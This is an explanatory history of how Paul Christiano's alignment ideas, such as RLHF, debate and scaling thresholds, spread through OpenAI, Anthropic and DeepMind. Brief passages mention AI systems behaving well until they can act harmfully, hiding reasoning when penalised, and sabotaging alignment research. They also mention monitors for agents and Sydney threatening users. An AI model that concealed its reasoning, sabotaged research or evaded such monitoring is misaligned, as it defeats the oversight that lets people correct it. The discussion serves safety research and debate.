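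The team's best-known experiment, reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), tested how well a strong AI can learn from a weak supervisor. A model at about the level of GPT-2 took the place of the human supervisor and labelled the training examples, and GPT-4 learned from those imperfect labels. When the training also encouraged GPT-4 to favour its own confident answers, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

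A student model can outperform its weaker teacher, but GPT-4 still fell short of its full ability, and the small model standing in for a human supervisor may not make the same kinds of mistakes as a person. Burns and colleagues concluded that methods like RLHF may work poorly on superhuman models without further research. Their approach differs from amplification and debate, which are meant to improve the supervision itself. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind have more hope for debate, because nobody yet understands generalisation well enough to rely on it.

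Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded their team less than a year into its four-year plan. Leike wrote that safety had become a lower priority than products, and he joined Anthropic to continue the same line of research.

### Anthropic: safety research on the largest models

Anthropic's plan begins with scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power. In 2023 Anthropic expected the computing power used to train the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years. It put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade above 10%. Christiano had used the same figure for the chance of prosaic AGI, but people often use 10% as the threshold for taking a risk seriously, so the match is weak evidence of influence.

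Anthropic argued that safety researchers need to keep testing their ideas on real systems, because it is hard to predict from theory alone which problems will arise. It also argued that they need the most capable models, because some serious problems may appear only near human level and methods such as debate don't work with small models. If large models turn out to be dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably have to come from large models.

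Anthropic thought that some problems might be intractable without near-human-level systems to study, which partly conflicts with Christiano's case for starting work before prosaic AGI exists.

The plan is closer to Christiano's thinking on what to do if alignment proves impossible. Anthropic considered three scenarios:

- In the optimistic one, existing methods such as RLHF are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption.
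- In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a large research effort can prevent it.
- In the pessimistic one, nobody can control an AI much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

In the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic would gather evidence that safety methods don't work and try to persuade the world to stop. Christiano had given MIRI a similar reason for working on a problem that might be infeasible. Anthropic also warned that the pessimistic scenario could look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

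Of Anthropic's six research directions, scalable oversight has the clearest link to Christiano. It includes debate and extensions of Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Anthropic wrote that its work on Constitutional AI and debate would not have been possible without earlier work on RLHF.

Process-oriented learning may also come from Christiano's ideas. It means rewarding an AI for taking steps that people understand and approve of, whatever the final result. This closely resembles approval-directed agents and MONA, but Anthropic cites no source for it, and other researchers had also studied feedback on individual steps.

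The other four directions have different roots or no obvious link to Christiano. Mechanistic interpretability, which Anthropic called a "big, risky bet", means working out what algorithms a neural network has learned. It grew out of work on image models that some of Anthropic's staff had done before they joined. The other three are tracing a model's outputs back to its training data, deliberately training small models to deceive in order to study deception safely, and measuring AI's effects on society.

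### Does frontier safety research feed a race?

A laboratory that studies frontier models has to build them, pay for them and keep up with its competitors. Critics object that this speeds up the development that the laboratory considers dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged a difficult trade-off but argued that too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers studying outdated systems.

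Anthropic also said that it generally doesn't publish research that makes AI more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, releasing it only after the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. Anthropic planned to commit publicly to not building models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could meet safety standards.

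By holding Claude back, Anthropic probably avoided adding to the race for a while. But under that policy, the timing of its releases depends largely on its competitors, and a laboratory that stays just behind the leader still gives the leader a reason to hurry. Anthropic's case for building frontier models is strongest if the important safety problems appear only in the largest models, and would be much weaker if researchers could learn nearly as much from smaller ones.

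### OpenAI's plan in 2026

OpenAI still plans to build an automated researcher but has broadened its role. The company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Fortune (2026). The system would choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Some people hope such systems will find new ways to align AI, but many safety experts fear what will happen when AI designs its own successors.

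The other two laboratories give automation a smaller part in their plans. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that alignment work makes AI systems more honest and easier to correct, which lets them assist with alignment research. Shah and colleagues want to automate that research where they can to speed it up, but automation is not their main aim. They also warn that a misaligned system could sabotage the research it does. The case for automation is strongest for problems that researchers already know how to measure, because an agent can try many fixes and keep the one that works. It is much harder to tell whether a fix will still work on a system more capable than its judges.

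Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed five layers of safety protection, ranging from an AI's values to the security of the whole system, according to The Decoder. One research area involves leaving parts of a model's written reasoning unsupervised during training, because a model penalised for bad thoughts may learn to hide them, as Shah and colleagues also warn. People would then lose a useful way of checking what the model is doing. OpenAI also has a team that develops oversight for systems already in use, including a monitor for the actions of its coding agent, according to the job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*.

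OpenAI has found that testing before release isn't enough. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave staff limited access to a model that can work alone for long periods. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access. The company restored limited access after adding new tests, monitoring of the model's entire sequence of actions, and more control for users.

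In a statement in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Pachocki later wrote that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards. On OpenAI's alignment research blog, he has also called for international coordination, which Christiano's essay treated as the fallback if nobody could align prosaic AGI. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that if the signs pointed to something close to its pessimistic scenario, one response could be to halt AI progress and work on safety in the meantime.

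## What the participants say caused what

The laboratories' plans show little about who persuaded whom. Several of the people involved have since discussed this, and they mostly credit particular methods and one another, not the 2016 essay.

### Christiano's account

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano explained that he had worked on RLHF because of views he had held since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to train it on people's ratings of the likely consequences of its actions, rather than try to write human values down as a formula.

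Christiano expected simple versions of training on human ratings to run into trouble, because people often can't judge consequences well and a system might behave until it had a chance to do serious harm, then act too quickly for anyone to correct it. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human ratings was impractical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong later. Christiano worked on RLHF partly to get past that objection, so that people would start on the harder problems.

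Christiano first posted on the subject in 2015, a year before the essay. The essay and the experiments therefore both seem to come from the same earlier views, and he would probably have run the experiments even if he had never written the essay.

Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and considered starting with simulated feedback, which would have been enough to show that a system can learn from a practical number of answers. Amodei, his manager, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling, and the experiments with Atari games and backflips followed.

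At the time, Christiano hoped to have RLHF working on language models by mid-2018 and a first version of amplification by the end of that year. Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher behind the first GPT model, helped him build a prototype in mid-2017. It used LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time, and didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano later called both schedules about 2.5 times too optimistic.

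Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. He wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate. He was more convinced than Christiano that language was the most important area to work on, and in 2018 he started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models the next year. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, and its work on summaries made the method look ready for products. Ryan Lowe came to lead the effort to put RLHF into production, and that effort became a separate team, which produced InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike succeeded him.

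Christiano's account of the sequence of events is believable, partly because he credits colleagues with several of the main decisions. His explanation of his motives calls for more caution, because he was answering critics who thought RLHF had done more harm than good.

### People who moved between the laboratories

| | OpenAI | DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2017–2021 | | Became a trustee in 2023 |
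| Amodei | 2016–2020 | | Co-founded it in 2021 |
| Irving | 2017–2019 | 2019–2024 | |
| Leike | 2021–2024 | Until 2021 | Joined in 2024 |

Anthropic began with seven people who left OpenAI together, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), a podcast interview with two of them. Members of the group had worked on the 2017 RLHF paper, scaling laws and *Concrete Problems*. Dario Amodei described the company as a bet on "scaling plus safety" that the group had already been making at OpenAI.

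Irving is the best witness to Christiano's influence on a colleague. At Google Brain, he knew about AI safety but hadn't seen an approach he liked. In Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, a March 2026 interview, the host asked how he had seen so early where AI was going. Irving replied that Amodei and Christiano already had a set of ideas about safety and the future of machine learning when he arrived at OpenAI, and that he went along with them. He also drew on complexity theory, which he applied in his work on debate.

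At DeepMind, Irving led the scalable alignment team, as he recalls in *Why I joined AISI*. The team's work included getting language models to support their claims with citations, which Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, described as a step towards making debate happen. Irving also brought a memo from OpenAI that argued for scaling up language models, according to the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. He wasn't the only channel of influence, since Leike and colleagues had published recursive reward modelling at DeepMind a year before he arrived.

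These moves show how Christiano's ideas could have spread, and Irving's testimony shows that in at least one case they did. But the moves can't show that a laboratory adopted a research programme because of someone it hired, since a laboratory that already likes an idea tends to hire people who work on it.

Irving and Amodei shared methods but disagreed about what those methods would achieve. In a later 2026 interview with Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours, Irving said that they had sketched out their disagreement on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that if developers trained a model on good behaviour and then scaled it up, the good behaviour would generalise. Irving expected an abrupt change as AI passed human level, where nobody has any data yet.

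Irving gave an example from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that had learned to answer factual questions without being racist. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Reed objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that better ones should generalise better. Irving accepted that they might, but didn't think anyone should rely on it.

Christiano continued to influence Anthropic after he left OpenAI. In a published conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, one recalled discussing with Christiano in late 2022 whether to pause scaling at some point until researchers had solved certain safety problems. They moved from a single cap to a series of thresholds, each with its own tests and safety measures. They thought other companies would be more likely to adopt the idea if it came from a third party, so Christiano designed a version outside Anthropic.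 Anthropic announced its own version, the responsible scaling policy, within a month or two of his. This is one of the clearest cases of his influence on a laboratory, though it concerns when to build a model rather than how to align it.

### Did OpenAI scale up its models for RLHF?

In the same conversation, Amodei said that using RLHF on language models was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because existing models weren't smart enough for it. Chris Olah, another co-founder, added that the scaling work belonged to the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI. The team thought forecasting AI trends would help persuade people to take safety seriously.

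People can't discuss their values with a program that loses track of the conversation. Amodei told Hao in 2019, "We want a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with." That remark is better evidence than the later conversation because he made it before Anthropic existed and before ChatGPT led critics to blame safety researchers for speeding up AI.

Anthropic put the point more cautiously in a footnote to its 2023 plan. It wrote that scaling laws had justified the expense, and that "another underlying motivation" was to get models that could read and write, which would make it easier to experiment with AI that engages with human values.

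Another motive was Amodei's more general belief in scaling. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, he described a document he said he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which was not specifically about language models. He also recalled that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, but OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, so at least one of those details is wrong. Such slips are normal after nine years, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on anyone's memory of what came first.

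Hao's book adds competition and money to the causes. By her account, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale its language model as fast as possible, to extend its lead, but not release it immediately. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as large-scale. Sutskever wanted to test his own ideas about scaling, and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, wanted to raise the company's profile. In April 2019, researchers demonstrated an enlarged GPT-2 to Bill Gates, who was resisting a Microsoft investment in OpenAI and wanted an AI that could digest books.

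Christiano has mentioned another argument that was common at OpenAI early on, the risk of a "hardware overhang". If AI research goes slowly while chips keep getting better, developers can later scale up suddenly, leaving society little time to adapt. Scaling early would make the change more gradual. Critics reply that buying more chips encourages manufacturers to make more, which speeds up AI development.

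So many motives for building GPT-3 are on record that RLHF can't have been OpenAI's only reason. It was probably a real reason for Amodei's safety team, which is still a notable effect for an alignment method. But in his essay, Christiano didn't advise safety researchers to build bigger models.

Christiano thinks the strongest argument that OpenAI's safety researchers did harm rests on their part in training language models, not on RLHF. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on mid-sized versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. He granted that they could have worked on approaches suited to small models while waiting for others to build the larger ones.

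### How much did RLHF speed up AI?

In a reply to Christiano's account, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that RLHF had made ChatGPT possible and was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He said ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated that it had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was built for conversation, anyone could easily try it, and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected that ordinary training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect to RLHF. OpenAI had released versions of its improved GPT-3 with and without RLHF, and in the comparisons he had seen, RLHF seemed to make a real but modest difference.

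Habryka answered that RLHF gives developers finer control over a chatbot, including over what it must not say, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. A model that does only slightly better on average can still be much safer to release to the public. In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that insulted and threatened users, and Habryka took this as support for his view. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. Another commenter pointed out that it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so it is weak evidence about the effects of RLHF.

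Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about whether somebody else would have developed RLHF. Christiano was confident that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. Habryka didn't count Schulman as independent, because Schulman also cared about safety, and he excluded Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind used RLHF for Sparrow in 2022, but Irving worked on Sparrow. The summariser that Böhm and others trained in 2019 is better evidence for Christiano's side, though it was a research project, not a product.

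The argument over money was partly a misunderstanding. Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, including what Google and Microsoft spend internally. An extra $10 billion would raise that total by 2% to 5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano guessed that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the $10 billion would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does.

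Christiano's estimate of "a few days" refers instead to his own contribution to RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020. He guessed that it sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and 0.3% of four years is about four days. All these figures are guesses that neither man could check.

Christiano had reason to play down his influence, because more influence would also mean more responsibility for speeding up AI. If RLHF was coming anyway, he deserves less of both the blame and the credit, and he seems to accept this. In October 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, that his work on RLHF was "mostly a case of acceleration". He also said that alignment makes AI more usable and so adds somewhat to its other dangers, but he thought it reduced the risk of an AI takeover by enough to be worth it.

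In 2023, Anthropic addressed whether RLHF "really" was safety research and wrote, "We believe that it was." One reason it gave was that developers may invest more in alignment work if it makes models more valuable. Habryka could cite the same effect as evidence of harm, since more valuable models also attract more investment in AI generally. Anthropic sells models trained with RLHF, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei has admitted the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure.

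### Amodei on "prosaic alignment"

The host of the 2022 podcast also asked whether Anthropic's strategy was a form of prosaic alignment. Amodei said he and his colleagues tended not to think in those terms. He said he had never been sure what counted as prosaic, since developers can combine a language model with a separate reasoning system or let it use outside tools.

Amodei's case for studying current models was nonetheless close to part of Christiano's essay. He said that even if future systems look very different, lessons from aligning today's would probably carry over, and would help more than speculation about future ones. He may have picked this up from Christiano, but he linked the preference of Anthropic's founders for experiments to their backgrounds in physics and other natural sciences, and he had argued for experimental safety research in *Concrete Problems* five months before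 the essay appeared. If the essay had guided Anthropic's founding, its chief executive would probably be more familiar with the term "prosaic AI alignment".
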